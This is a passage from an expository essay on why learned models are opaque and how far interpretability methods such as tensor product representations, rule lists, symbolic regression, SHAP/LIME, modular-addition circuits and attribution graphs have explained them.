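With T tokens and a vocabulary of size V, this takes at most T × V attempts. In practice, the algorithm uses gradients to choose which tokens to try first. It recovered all 100 of the 20-token test prompts exactly from GPT-2, in 28 seconds on average, while trying tokens at random took more than an hour. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) ran the published program on 100 other prompts, and it recovered all of them exactly. Nobody has found an efficient way to recover a prompt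 from the last hidden state alone.

These models, then, do not lose the original components. But we usually know the prompt already. If a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", recovering those five words from its hidden states does not tell us why it chose "Paris". An encrypted letter also preserves everything in the original, but a person who can't decrypt it can't learn what it says. Nikolaou and colleagues make a more modest claim, that when a method fails to find some fact about the prompt in the hidden states, the information was still there. To explain an output, we also need to know how the model arranges that information and whether the model uses it.

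### Finding parts with meanings

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, investigated how networks arrange information. To represent "cats chase dogs", a network has to record which animal does the chasing. Adding up a vector, or list of numbers, for each word isn't enough, because "dogs chase cats" would get the same total.

In 1990 Paul Smolensky, who co-wrote the paper, proposed a way to do this. Each part of a structure is a "filler", such as "cats", and each position is a "role", such as subject. We multiply every number in the filler's vector f by every number in its role's vector r, which gives a table of numbers written f ⊗ r. Then we add together the tables for all the fillers. Suppose "cats" is (1, 2), "dogs" is (3, 1), subject is (1, 0) and object is (0, 1). If we leave out the verb, "cats chase dogs" becomes a table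 whose columns are (1, 2) and (3, 1). In "dogs chase cats" the columns are swapped. To find the subject, we read the first column.

The version that McCoy and colleagues tested also mixes all the entries together:

E = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

Here W is a grid of weights and b is a list of constants. After the mixing, E need not contain any single number that stands for "cats". E is a distributed representation, but we can still recover the parts if the role vectors are suitably independent and multiplying by W has not lost information.

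To test whether trained networks store information like this, the researchers chose a set of roles and fitted f, r, W and b so that E came as close as possible to a network's own vectors. They then replaced those vectors with the equation's and checked whether the network still gave the right answers. They began with small networks of four designs that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of up to six letters. When the roles were positions counted from both ends of the list, the networks' average accuracy after the replacement was above 99% in eleven of the twelve combinations of design and task, and 97.3% in the other. When every letter had the same role, so that the equation ignored order, the replacement worked badly.

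They also found structure of this kind in seven language models and studied one, GPT-OSS-20b, in more detail. It did arithmetic, solved syllogisms, predicted the output of short Python programs, and rewrote sentences as passives, questions or present-tense statements. When the researchers replaced its vectors for the varying part of the input in every layer, accuracy stayed within 2.36% of the original on all six tasks, with the largest gap in arithmetic.

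If the equation is right, we should also be able to change one part of what the model has stored. To turn the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 into an 8, the researchers subtracted the vector for "3 in this position" and added the one for "8 in this position". The model should then answer −34 instead of −14, and this kind of edit worked 97.8% of the time. The table gives some other results.

| Edit to GPT-OSS's hidden states | Success rate |
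|---|---|
| Change an element of a list in a program | 99% |
| Change which function a program calls | 95% |
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 98% |
| Move a relative clause from the object to the subject | 96% |
| Move a prepositional phrase from the object to the subject | 89% |

Across 31 kinds of edit, the average was 90.3%. This result is much better evidence than a good fit alone, because it shows that the model's answers depend on the parts the equation describes.

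Fodor and Pylyshyn had anticipated one way this could mislead. A network might have one feature for "John as lover" and an unrelated one for "John as loved". It could then represent both sentences, but nothing would connect the ability to understand one with the ability to understand the other. McCoy and colleagues tested for this by fitting the equation without some combinations, such as the letter C in third place. If the network stored each combination separately, the equation could not predict the missing ones. With three missing combinations in an example, guessing where the three items belong would succeed one time in six. The equation did clearly better than guessing for almost every network, though GPT-OSS's arithmetic was one of the exceptions.

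So we can find meaningful parts in at least some distributed representations, which Saba said was impossible. But the equation falls well short of explaining everything the model does. The researchers had to propose the roles themselves, and they used simple tasks with predictable formats. The equation describes how GPT-OSS stores 3 × −4 but not how it multiplies, which other researchers study by tracing circuits inside networks.

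The equation may also not be entirely faithful to the model. In one experiment, the researchers trained a separate network to reconstruct complicated sentences from a language model's hidden state at the final full stop. For a middle layer of GPT-OSS, the network succeeded 71% of the time with the real hidden states and 96% of the time with the equation's approximations. McCoy and colleagues take this to mean that language models are close to being systems of symbols, but not quite. If so, the equation is a simplified version of what the model stores, and it may fail to explain mistakes caused by the irregularities it leaves out.

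*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) proposes more broadly that equations of this form can account for the findings of several other methods for studying networks. It argues that an account of a network's representations should ideally let us construct them without running the network. A list of saved activations would not meet this demanding standard.

### Levels of explanation and systematic reasons

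Griffiths and colleagues use the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between two levels of description. At the computational level, we describe the problem a system has to solve, and at the algorithmic level, the representations and steps it uses to solve it. They think that symbolic descriptions, such as grammar and logic, are most useful at the computational level, for both people and machines, and that networks better describe the steps.

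This matters because an explanation can be true at one level and false at the other. Suppose a language model writes "the keys to the cabinet are" and we say that it chose "are" because the subject is plural. This correctly describes the English rule that the answer satisfies. But the model might have chosen "are" because "keys" often comes shortly before it, without representing a subject at all. We can't tell from the answer which explanation is right. The editing experiments on GPT-OSS help because they change the stored grammatical role and show that the output changes with it. McCoy and colleagues accordingly give symbols a larger part in the network's internal processing than Griffiths and colleagues do in their paper, which McCoy also co-wrote.

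Queloz argues that recombinable parts are only a small share of what we want from a system that gives reasons. For eighteenth-century philosophers such as Kant, systematic thought was consistent, coherent, comprehensive and based on few principles. A language model can understand both "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" and still fall short of this, for example by defending one answer with a principle and ignoring that principle in the next. Queloz calls building networks that meet this broader ideal the "hard systematicity challenge", but adds that how systematic a model needs to be depends on what we need it for.

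This requirement concerns the content of a model's output, and a model could fail it without being opaque. Suppose a bank's program applies one rule to loan applications in the morning and a conflicting rule in the afternoon. Its decisions would not form a coherent policy, and an applicant could reasonably complain. But "you applied in the afternoon" would still be a transparent explanation for a rejection.

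## What makes a learned model opaque, and can learning produce a readable one?

Saba blames the opacity of neural networks on how they store information. Other writers blame the number of parameters, the functions between the layers or how training adjusts the weights. According to Facchini and Termine, most researchers in the field assume that opacity comes from complexity and a lack of symbols. The cause matters because some of these properties come with almost any learning from examples and others only with certain models.

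Anders Søgaard, a computer scientist at the University of Copenhagen, proposed taking a small model that everyone finds transparent and adding one property suspected of causing opacity. If the model becomes opaque, that property is enough to cause it.

Søgaard applies the test to two kinds of opacity. A model is inference-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot say why it gives a certain output for a certain input. It is training-opaque if they cannot say how the training data led to its parameters. A doctor can likewise justify a diagnosis by pointing to a patch on the X-ray or by recalling earlier patients with the same symptoms.

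### Five possible causes

One of Søgaard's transparent models is a decision tree, a set of nested questions that a program learns from data. It sorts coloured blocks:

- If the block is red, output 1 for a cylinder and 0 for a box.
- If the block is blue, output 0 for a cylinder and 1 for a box.

This rule is easy to follow, yet it is nonlinear: no weighted sum of colour and shape can reproduce it. A sum that scores red cylinders above red boxes must give cylinders extra weight, so it will also score blue cylinders above blue boxes. Nonlinearity alone therefore does not make a model opaque. The nonlinear functions inside networks are also simple individually. One of them turns negative totals into zero, much as an income tax charges nothing on earnings below a tax-free allowance.

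Calculating with real numbers instead of discrete symbols does not by itself make a model opaque. A decision tree that tests whether someone is over 15 years old and above a certain height is clear. So is a small Naive Bayes model, which calculates how much each feature, such as a word in a film review, raises or lowers the probability of a class, and then combines the results.

Søgaard concludes that size is enough to make a model inference-opaque. We can grasp that a short review was classified as positive because four positive words outweighed two negative ones. But nobody can keep thousands of words with different weights in mind, and a decision tree with a million questions is just as hard to follow. Size isn't enough to make a model training-opaque, because each parameter of a huge Naive Bayes model is still a proportion that anyone can recompute, such as the share of positive reviews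 that contain the word "good".

Training-opacity comes from learning incrementally. A neural network changes its weights after each small batch of examples, so the result can depend on the order of the batches. Suppose a model has one parameter, which starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each number the model receives. If the model receives 2 and then 10, the parameter goes to 1 and then 5.5. If it receives 10 and then 2, the parameter goes to 5 and then 3.5. The average of the two numbers, by contrast, is 6 in either order. When a model trains on millions of examples in a random order that nobody saved, we can't retrace how it got its values, even if it has only two parameters.

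But incrementality does not cause inference-opacity. By an extraordinary coincidence, one network's random initial weights could exactly match the weights another network reached through training. The two networks would be equally hard to read, even though the first was never trained.

*Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) calls network training transparent because it follows a known algorithm. This is compatible with Søgaard's view, because we can know the rule for each step without knowing which steps led to a particular weight. Saving the order of the batches would help, but someone would still have to follow millions of updates.

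The remaining possible cause of opacity is instrumentality. Nobody assigned meanings to a network's hidden units, the ones between input and output. Søgaard compares them to compound quantities such as mass, which is volume times density. A small decision tree that splits on mass is no harder to understand than one that splits on volume.

| Property | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
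|---|---|---|
| Size | Yes | No |
| Continuity | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | No | No |
| Instrumentality | No | No |
| Incrementality | No | Yes, unless the order provably makes no difference |

### Do the parts need meanings?

This comparison makes the case against instrumentality look weaker than it is, because we already have a concept of mass. A hidden unit might instead compute 0.7 × volume − 0.2 × density, which is just as easy to calculate but means nothing to a physicist.

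Søgaard counts Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith among those who attribute the opacity of networks to a lack of semantics. Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *Making AI Meaningful Again*, do argue that networks lack semantics. For example, a network may recognise cows by the green grass that usually surrounds them, without learning what the picture is about. As a remedy, they propose translating text into logic using an ontology, a catalogue of the kinds of things there are and how they relate. But they attribute opacity itself to networks being "very long polynomials", which is close to Søgaard's own explanation. Some of the other limits they described no longer hold. For example, they doubted that networks could work out what "it" refers to in "The cat caught the mouse because it was slow", which current language models do easily.

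The philosopher Florian Boge makes a stronger case. In the equation for a weight bouncing on a spring, one symbol stands for the weight's position and another for friction. In a trained network, only the inputs and outputs have such meanings, and training adjusts everything in between until the predictions are accurate. Boge therefore distinguishes how a network learned from what it learned.

Boge illustrates the second question with particle physics. In a 2014 study, researchers trained several learning programs on simulated data from particle collisions. Some runs used only basic measurements, and others added quantities that physicists calculate from them, such as the mass of a particle that had decayed. A deep network did nearly as well without the calculated quantities, so it had apparently found equivalent information by itself. In a 2018 study, other physicists removed the information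 about mass from their data. In one of their two cases, the network could no longer distinguish the particle they were looking for from the background, which showed that it had relied on mass. They learned this without interpreting the network's weights, but they had to think of mass first. Boge worries that a network may one day find a pattern in new data for which scientists have no concept.

*Interpretability in Deep Time Series Models Demands Semantic Alignment* (2026) draws a similar distinction. A model's calculation can be easy to follow even though its steps have nothing to do with the concepts experts use. This explains part of the disagreement between Søgaard, who counts a small model as transparent if we can follow the calculation, and Boge, who wants to know what the calculation is about.

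Some experimental evidence supports Boge. In 2018 Stephen Muggleton and colleagues tested how well people understood short logic programs. Understanding depended on how complex the program was and on whether its concepts had meaningless names. So missing meanings make even a small model harder to understand, though this does not show that they make it opaque.

### Can harmless properties combine?

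Søgaard tests one property at a time, but several properties might cause opacity together even if none does so alone. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, for instance, attributes opacity to the combination of high dimensionality, nonlinearity and partly random training. Søgaard replies that not all deep networks have all five properties, since some use only binary parameters. He also points to online random forests (collections of decision trees that change as new data arrive), which are instrumental and incremental, yet easy to read when small. He knows of no small model that is inference-opaque, and suggests that there are none.

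This reply leaves some combinations untested. Nonlinearity might lower the size at which a model becomes opaque. In a linear model with 432 parameters, each input contributes separately to the total, so a patient reader could go through the contributions one by one. *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published in January 2026, includes a nonlinear network with the same number of parameters. It takes ten numbers in sequence and identifies the position of the second largest with 95.3% accuracy.

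ARC's researchers worked out parts of this network. For example, two of its 16 hidden units together track the largest number so far. *Okay, you successfully nerd-sniped me into interpreting the model :)*, by a reader of their post, approximates four other units with a formula that uses the largest number so far, the second largest, and how long ago the largest appeared. But the biggest network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has only 32 parameters. *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (Hilton, August 2026) still describes such models as "remarkably challenging to fully interpret".

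Under ARC's strict standard, an explanation must let us deduce efficiently from the weights how often the network is right, without testing it on sample inputs. Søgaard asks only why the network gives a certain output for a certain input. We could calculate that output by hand with fewer than 2,900 multiplications, which would take about eight hours at ten seconds each. Even then, probably no one would understand why the network chose the seventh position. If no one would, Søgaard's suggestion holds only if 432 parameters already count as large.

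### A loan tree from eight examples

If size is the main cause of inference-opacity, a program that learns a model from examples but keeps it small should produce a model we can read. Suppose a bank has records of eight borrowers.

| Borrower | Income | Missed a payment before? | Owns a home? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £25,000 | No | Yes | Repaid |
| B | £30,000 | No | No | Repaid |
| C | £45,000 | No | No | Repaid |
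| D | £55,000 | No | Yes | Repaid |
| E | £22,000 | Yes | No | Defaulted |
| F | £28,000 | Yes | Yes | Defaulted |
| G | £35,000 | Yes | No | Defaulted |
| H | £50,000 | Yes | Yes | Repaid |

A tree-building program looks for the question that best separates the borrowers who repaid from those who defaulted. Real programs compare questions using slightly more refined measures, but here we can count wrong predictions. If we predict "repaid" for everyone, we make three mistakes. If we ask about missed payments and predict the more common outcome in each group, we make only one, on borrower H. The best question about income leaves two mistakes and the question about homes leaves three, so the tree starts with missed payments.

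All four borrowers who had never missed a payment repaid, so that branch is finished. Of the other four, those who defaulted earned £35,000 or less, and H earned £50,000. The program puts the boundary halfway between. The finished tree makes these predictions:

- No missed payment: will repay.
- Missed payment, income of at least £42,500: will repay.
- Missed payment, lower income: will default.

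The program learned this tree by induction, and the tree is transparent. If the bank turns down someone who has missed a payment and earns £38,000, we can say exactly why, and what would have changed the decision. So induction as such does not prevent transparent explanations. The bank may still have reason not to trust the rule, because it is based on only eight people.

Even a readable model can give a poor explanation. Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, warns that decision trees can give explanations with arbitrarily many redundant conditions. Following our tree's questions for borrower H gives the explanation "You missed a payment and you earn at least £42,500", but the missed payment is redundant because the tree accepts everyone with that income. Marques-Silva recommends using automated logical reasoning to find which conditions guarantee the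 output, even for models that look simple.

### Rule lists and additive models

Our program chose one question at a time, so it might have missed a better combination. Programs that learn optimal rule lists search for the best list as a whole. A rule list is a series of "if" statements that one checks in order, with a default at the end. The program minimises

cost = (mistakes / number of examples) + λ × (number of rules)

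where λ is the price that the user puts on each extra rule. We can write the loan tree as a list with two rules and a default. If λ is 0.01, this list costs 0.02, since it makes no mistakes. A list with only the rule about missed payments costs 1/8 + 0.01 = 0.135. Any list with three or more rules costs at least 0.03, however accurate it is, so the program can skip all of them. By excluding whole families of lists like this, it can prove that its answer is the best one. If the user raises λ to 0.2, the single rule wins, with a cost of 0.325 against 0.4.

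Søgaard recommends the same sort of compromise for explaining a large network, looking for a stand-in that is as small and as faithful to the network as possible.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin and colleagues used optimal rule lists to predict whether defendants in Florida would be arrested again within two years. Their list predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. The list was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts have used. COMPAS has a secret formula and can take in more than 130 items of information. Anyone who reads the rule list can see that it treats young men differently from young women, and can object to that.

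In 2019 Rudin argued that we should use models like this for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. One reason is that a simpler stand-in for an opaque model always gets some inputs wrong. Rudin also denies that we usually have to give up accuracy. When the inputs are already meaningful, as age and income are, simple models often predict about as well as complicated ones. Many models tend to fit such data almost equally well, and if there are enough of them, one is likely to be simple. This is a reason to look for a simple model, but it doesn't guarantee that every task has one.

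Generalized additive models allow more detail than a few rules. They give each feature its own curve and add up the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Here p is the probability of, say, repaying a loan. The program learns the constant β₀ and the shape of each curve from the data, and the reader sees one graph per feature. Suppose the constant is 1.0, an income of £50,000 adds 0.8 and a missed payment subtracts 1.2. The total is 0.6, which corresponds to a probability of about 65%.

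In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model of this type that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. In the model, asthma lowered the risk. Patients with asthma had in fact died less often in the hospital records, because doctors had given them more intensive care. A hospital that used the predictions to decide whom to send home could have killed people. Since asthma had its own term in the model, the researchers could see the problem and correct it. A neural network could have learned the same pattern without anyone noticing.

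### Do people understand learned logic programs?

Inductive logic programming learns rules about how things are related. The user supplies background knowledge, positive examples and negative examples. As Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, describe it, the program then looks for rules that, together with the background knowledge, imply all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. Suppose the background knowledge is that Ann is a parent of Bob and Bob is a parent of Cara. The positive example is that Ann is Cara's grandparent, and the negative example is that Ann is Bob's grandparent. The program can learn

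grandparent(X, Y) ← parent(X, Z) and parent(Z, Y)

In words, X is a grandparent of Y if X is a parent of someone who is a parent of Y.

In 1988 the computer scientist Donald Michie set a demanding standard that he called ultra-strong machine learning. The system has to teach people what it has learned, so that they do the task better than people who studied only the training examples. Muggleton and colleagues tested this in 2018 by measuring how accurately people could classify new cases after studying a program briefly and then putting it away. Participants could not work out one relational concept from examples, but they could apply it correctly after reading the definition that a learning system had found.

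Later experiments found similar benefits for a simple game and for rediscovering a sorting algorithm. They also found that an explanation does harm when following it takes more effort than solving the problem.

Ai and colleagues tried to automate the explanations. Their participants had to find a faulty component in an electrical circuit by choosing the most informative test. If any of eight components could be faulty, a test that splits them evenly yields one bit of information, while one that splits them one and seven yields only 0.54. A logic programming system learned this strategy from five circuits, one at a time, and language models turned its programs into plain English. Three language models, two of which had also written explanations, rated these explanations above the handwritten templates of earlier studies.

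But people who read these explanations did no better than people who had learned by themselves. Concise explanations by experts helped only the participants who had done well to begin with. Ai and colleagues call their results exploratory and suspect that the explanations were too complex for the task. If so, a program can be readable line by line without giving readers an understanding they can use.

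### Physical laws from trained networks

Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits the data, whereas most statistical methods only fit the numbers in a formula that someone has chosen. A program called PySR starts with a population of formulas built from operations such as addition and multiplication. It keeps the ones that fit well for their length, makes small random changes to them, swaps parts between them and adjusts their constants. After many rounds, it lists the best formula it has found at each level of complexity.

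Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026), in *SymTorch*, applied PySR to parts of trained neural networks. In one experiment, they simulated four particles that pushed or pulled on each other according to a known law, and trained a network to predict each particle's acceleration. One part of the network computed a "message", a list of numbers, for each pair of particles. Another part added up the messages for each particle, just as forces add up, and predicted its acceleration. They show that if each message has only as many numbers as the force has directions, here two, an accurate network's messages must be mixtures of the true force's horizontal and vertical parts.

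For a force that weakens with the square of the distance r, PySR chose this formula for one number in the message:

message ≈ m₂ × (Δx + 0.59 × Δy) / r³ + 0.08

The formula also has a scaling factor, which we can ignore here. Δx and Δy are the horizontal and vertical distances between the particles, and m₂ is the mass of the particle exerting the force. The horizontal and vertical parts of an inverse-square force are proportional to Δx / r³ and Δy / r³, so the message is the expected mixture of the two. PySR selected this formula, which has complexity 18, because the best formula of complexity 16 had twice the error, and one of complexity 20 reduced the error by only 2%.

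The researchers tested five network designs on four force laws and examined two numbers per message, so each design could give up to eight correct formulas. A formula counts as correct in the table if it has the right form, even if it includes a small extra constant or only one of the two directions. The other columns give the networks' errors in predicting acceleration.

| Network design | Correct formulas | Charge | 1/r | 1/r² | Spring |
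|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 numbers per message | 4 of 8 | 18.20 | 0.26 | 24.07 | 0.24 |
| 2 numbers per message | 8 of 8 | 19.12 | 0.25 | 25.25 | 0.16 |
| Cut from 100 to 2 during training | 8 of 8 | 19.40 | 0.28 | 23.77 | 0.23 |
| 100 numbers, penalty for large values | 6 of 8 | 18.06 | 0.32 | 21.67 | 0.20 |
| 100 numbers, random noise added | 4 of 8 | 39.80 | 15.40 | 57.80 | 7.29 |

Limiting the messages to two numbers made the network much easier to read, with little loss of accuracy. Its error was about 5% higher than the standard design's for two of the laws and lower for the other two. In another experiment, with a chaotic system, the formulas had almost twice the network's error on the trajectory it had trained on, but they predicted better than the network on average over 200 new trajectories.

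However, the researchers already knew the force laws and gave PySR suitable ingredients, such as the distance r. The standard network also predicted well but yielded only half of the formulas. Tan and colleagues cite a 2025 study of a transformer that predicted planetary orbits accurately. Symbolic regression on its predictions gave different force laws for different samples instead of recovering Newton's law of gravitation. A network can evidently predict well without having learned a law that we could read off.

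### Photographs and language

All of these successes relied on inputs that already meant something, such as income, age or distance, or on a design that forced the network to find a few simple quantities. Each number in a photograph means little by itself. A short decision tree for recognising cats would have to test whether, say, the 4,017th number is above 0.6. This would explain nothing about cats, and it would not work anyway, since the cat could be anywhere in the picture.

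Rudin and colleagues have built image networks that compare parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. Such a network can identify a bird by matching the bird's head to one in a training picture. We can see which parts it matched, but a deep network still calculates how similar they are, and that calculation is as hard to read as an ordinary deep network's.

Tan and colleagues also tried their method on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model with 28 layers. In some layers, they replaced the feed-forward part, which processes each token separately, with formulas. To make the search for formulas manageable, they first compressed each part's inputs to 32 numbers and its outputs to 8. Replacing four layers increased the model's error in predicting text by roughly 10%, mostly because of the compression. The 32 numbers are mixtures of the layer's inputs with no known meaning, so a reader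 can follow the arithmetic in these formulas but can't tell what it represents.

Nobody has yet trained a model that is as easy to read as a rule list and labels photographs or writes text as well as a large neural network. These cases therefore don't refute the narrower claim that learning from examples leads to opaque models when the task is as complicated as vision or language. Such tasks may need large models, and some complex behaviour provably has no short explanation. But a large model could still contain parts that we can understand one at a time, such as the two units that track the largest number in ARC's network.

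## How much of a large trained network has been explained?

Researchers have two main ways to explain a network that nobody designed to be readable. Attribution methods score each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers study the network's internals and try to work out what computation it performs.

An explanation of either kind can be faithful, graspable and complete, or only some of these. Completeness is the share of what the network did that the explanation covers. The nine-month recital of ResNet50's parameters would be faithful and complete, but no one could grasp it. Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, compares explanations to lossy compression. People can take in only so much, so an explanation they can grasp has to leave out more as models grow.

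### Scoring the inputs

A saliency map colours each pixel in a picture by how much changing that pixel slightly would change the score for a label. LIME, from 2016, runs the model on many altered versions of the input and fits a simple sum to the results, giving more weight to versions closer to the original. SHAP, from 2017, uses a formula that game theorists devised for sharing winnings among players. It adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the difference each one makes.

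Suppose a tiny network has two inputs, x for ears and y for whiskers. Each is 1 if the feature is visible and 0 if it is not. The network's score for "cat" is

f(x, y) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x − y)

The score is 1 if the ears or the whiskers are visible, and 0 if neither is. Our picture shows both.

- **Saliency:** 1 − x − y equals −1, and it stays negative if we change x or y slightly. The score doesn't move, so both features get 0.
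- **SHAP:** If we add the ears first, the score rises from 0 to 1. If we add them after the whiskers, it is already 1. The average is 1/2, and the whiskers also get 1/2.
- **LIME:** There are four possible versions of the picture. Suppose we count the original fully, the versions with one feature missing half as much, and the version with neither a quarter as much. The sum that fits best is 4/9 + x/3 + y/3, so each feature gets 1/3.

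The three calculations are all correct, but they measure different things. Their scores are easy to understand, yet none of them shows that the network's rule is "ears or whiskers". SHAP, for example, would also give 1/2 to each feature if the network required both.

Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, show how an approximate explanation could mislead someone. In their invented example, a neural network decides whom a law school admits, using only an admission test score and a grade average. The boundary between acceptance and rejection is a curve, and a LIME-style explanation replaces it with a straight line. The line is very close to the curve for applicants who scored about 165 on the test, but for those who scored 175 it puts the required grade average at about 3.0, when the network requires 3.4. LIME would normally draw a new line for each applicant,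 which reduces this error. But a rejected applicant wants to know what to change, and a large enough change may take her outside the range where her line is accurate.

In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test of faithfulness. If a saliency map depends on what a network has learned, it should change when the learned weights are replaced with random ones. Some methods passed, including GradCAM, but the maps from Guided GradCAM hardly changed when the researchers randomised the network's later layers. Such maps can look convincing because they trace the outlines of objects, even if the network has learned nothing about them. Guided GradCAM was one of the favourites in Holmberg's user study, so whether people find a map useful is a poor guide to its faithfulness.

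Later tests found other failures. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues showed that a dishonest developer could fool LIME and SHAP, because both methods query the model with altered inputs that often look unlike real data. The researchers built a model that based its predictions on race for real defendants but on an irrelevant feature for altered records. The explanations then often listed the irrelevant feature as the most important. In 2022 Adebayo and others reported that several kinds of post hoc explanation were ineffective at revealing a model's reliance on a misleading cue when the user did not already know which cue to look for.

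### Addition on a circle

The best-known complete success of mechanistic interpretability is the explanation of a network that does clock arithmetic. The network adds two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and wraps round at 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. At first it only memorised the training pairs, but after about 10,000 passes through the data it also got nearly all the other pairs right.

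The researchers found that the network had learned to add by rotating around a circle:

1. It turns each number a into an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, and stores the cosine and sine of the angle. It does the same for b.
2. It combines them using the identity cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb), and a similar one for the sine. This gives the angle for a + b.
3. For each possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)). This equals 1, its highest value, when c is the correct answer.

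With a single value of k, the correct answer would score 1 and the closest wrong answer 0.998. The network therefore uses five values (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the results. If we count all five equally, the correct answer to 100 + 20 scores 5, while the wrong answer 8 scores about −2.

We can check this explanation because it predicts numbers throughout the network. A sum of the five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the output scores. Nanda and colleagues replaced the outputs of 433 of the 512 hidden units with simple formulas from the theory, which raised the error by 3% and left the accuracy unchanged. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores made the error much larger, but removing every frequency except those five reduced it by 70%. The researchers could also test the network on every possible pair of numbers, so they didn't have to guess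 how it would behave on untested inputs.

This explanation is faithful, nearly complete, and understandable to anyone who remembers some trigonometry. The network has more than 200,000 parameters, yet we understand it better than ARC's network with 432. How hard a network is to understand evidently depends on whether it has learned something regular, as well as on its size.

The explanation also clarified how the network learned. By measuring how well the five frequencies worked on their own, the researchers found that the circuit had formed gradually, mostly before the network's seemingly sudden improvement on new pairs. That improvement came when the network shed its memorised answers. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) adds a theory of how training produces such frequencies from random starting weights in a simpler two-layer network.

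However, the analysis took a lot of manual work, and it doesn't automatically apply to the next network. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that other researchers found different mechanisms for the same task under different training settings. It proposes a more abstract algorithm that all these mechanisms share.

### Attribution graphs

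Large language models are harder to explain partly because a single hidden unit often responds to several unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) deal with this by training a second network to imitate the model's feed-forward parts. This second network is built from "features". Only a few are active at once, and many correspond to recognisable concepts. For a given prompt, the researchers then trace how the active features influence each other and the output, producing a diagram they call an attribution graph.

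In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, using 30 million features. The model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The researchers found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which together with features for capitals led to "Austin". A shortcut also led more directly from Dallas to Austin. To test the graph, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated features for California instead. The model then answered "Sacramento".

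The method can also reveal things that are hard to guess from the output. When Claude wrote a rhyming couplet ending in "rabbit", features for that word were active before it began the second line. The researchers found signs of such planning in about half of the poems they examined.

These cases are the successes, and Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, the findings covered only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The graphs also show what information the model moved from one word to another, but none of the computation that caused it to do so.

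The imitation is also imperfect. For a smaller, 18-layer model, the best version predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original completed correctly, but with less than 80% confidence. For Haiku, the features failed to reproduce about 22% of the feed-forward parts' output, by a standard measure of error. When researchers study a prompt, they add correction terms to make the output match exactly, but nobody can interpret these terms.

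A full graph can have millions of connections, so Ameisen and colleagues delete the less important parts. The table shows the result for one prompt about an acronym. The completeness score roughly measures what share of the influence on the graph's important parts comes from features still in the graph.

| Nodes left in the graph | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
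| 27 | 0.58 |

Most people would rather read a graph with 27 nodes than one with 236, but the smaller graph leaves out much more, which is an example of Sarkar's compression problem.

To test how faithful the graphs were to the original model, the researchers suppressed features in that model and compared the effects with those predicted from the graphs. The strength of one feature's influence on another in the graphs predicted the actual effect well, with a rank correlation of 0.72. But when they compared the whole imitation with the original, the differences grew from layer to layer.

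*Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes how the imitation can produce the right outputs through the wrong steps. In a toy network whose true circuit the researchers knew, it sometimes turned a computation with several steps into a sum of single steps. Training it to use few active features encouraged this error. In the Dallas example, such an error would hide the step through Texas. The experiment with California is good evidence that this step is real, but most connections in most graphs have not been tested this way. Other people can now run these tests themselves, since several groups have rebuilt the method for openly available models such as Gemma-2-2B, according to Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen.

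### Training networks with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the network itself simpler. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), they trained small language models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero, leaving only about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then looked for the smallest circuit that still did the task well when all the other parts were fixed at their average values. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

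One task was to close quoted text with a matching single or double quotation mark. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, a part of the model called an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text. That second signal determines which mark the model writes.

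Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. It detects opening brackets and averages this signal over all the text so far. If this is right, a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with only one bracket, a kind of mistake that a highlighted picture doesn't let us predict. Gao and colleagues tested this, and the model made the predicted mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability.

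The researchers also checked that the circuits were sufficient and necessary. The circuits did the tasks with the rest of the model held fixed, and the models did badly when only the circuits were removed. So the explanations are faithful as far as these tests show, and some are very easy to understand.

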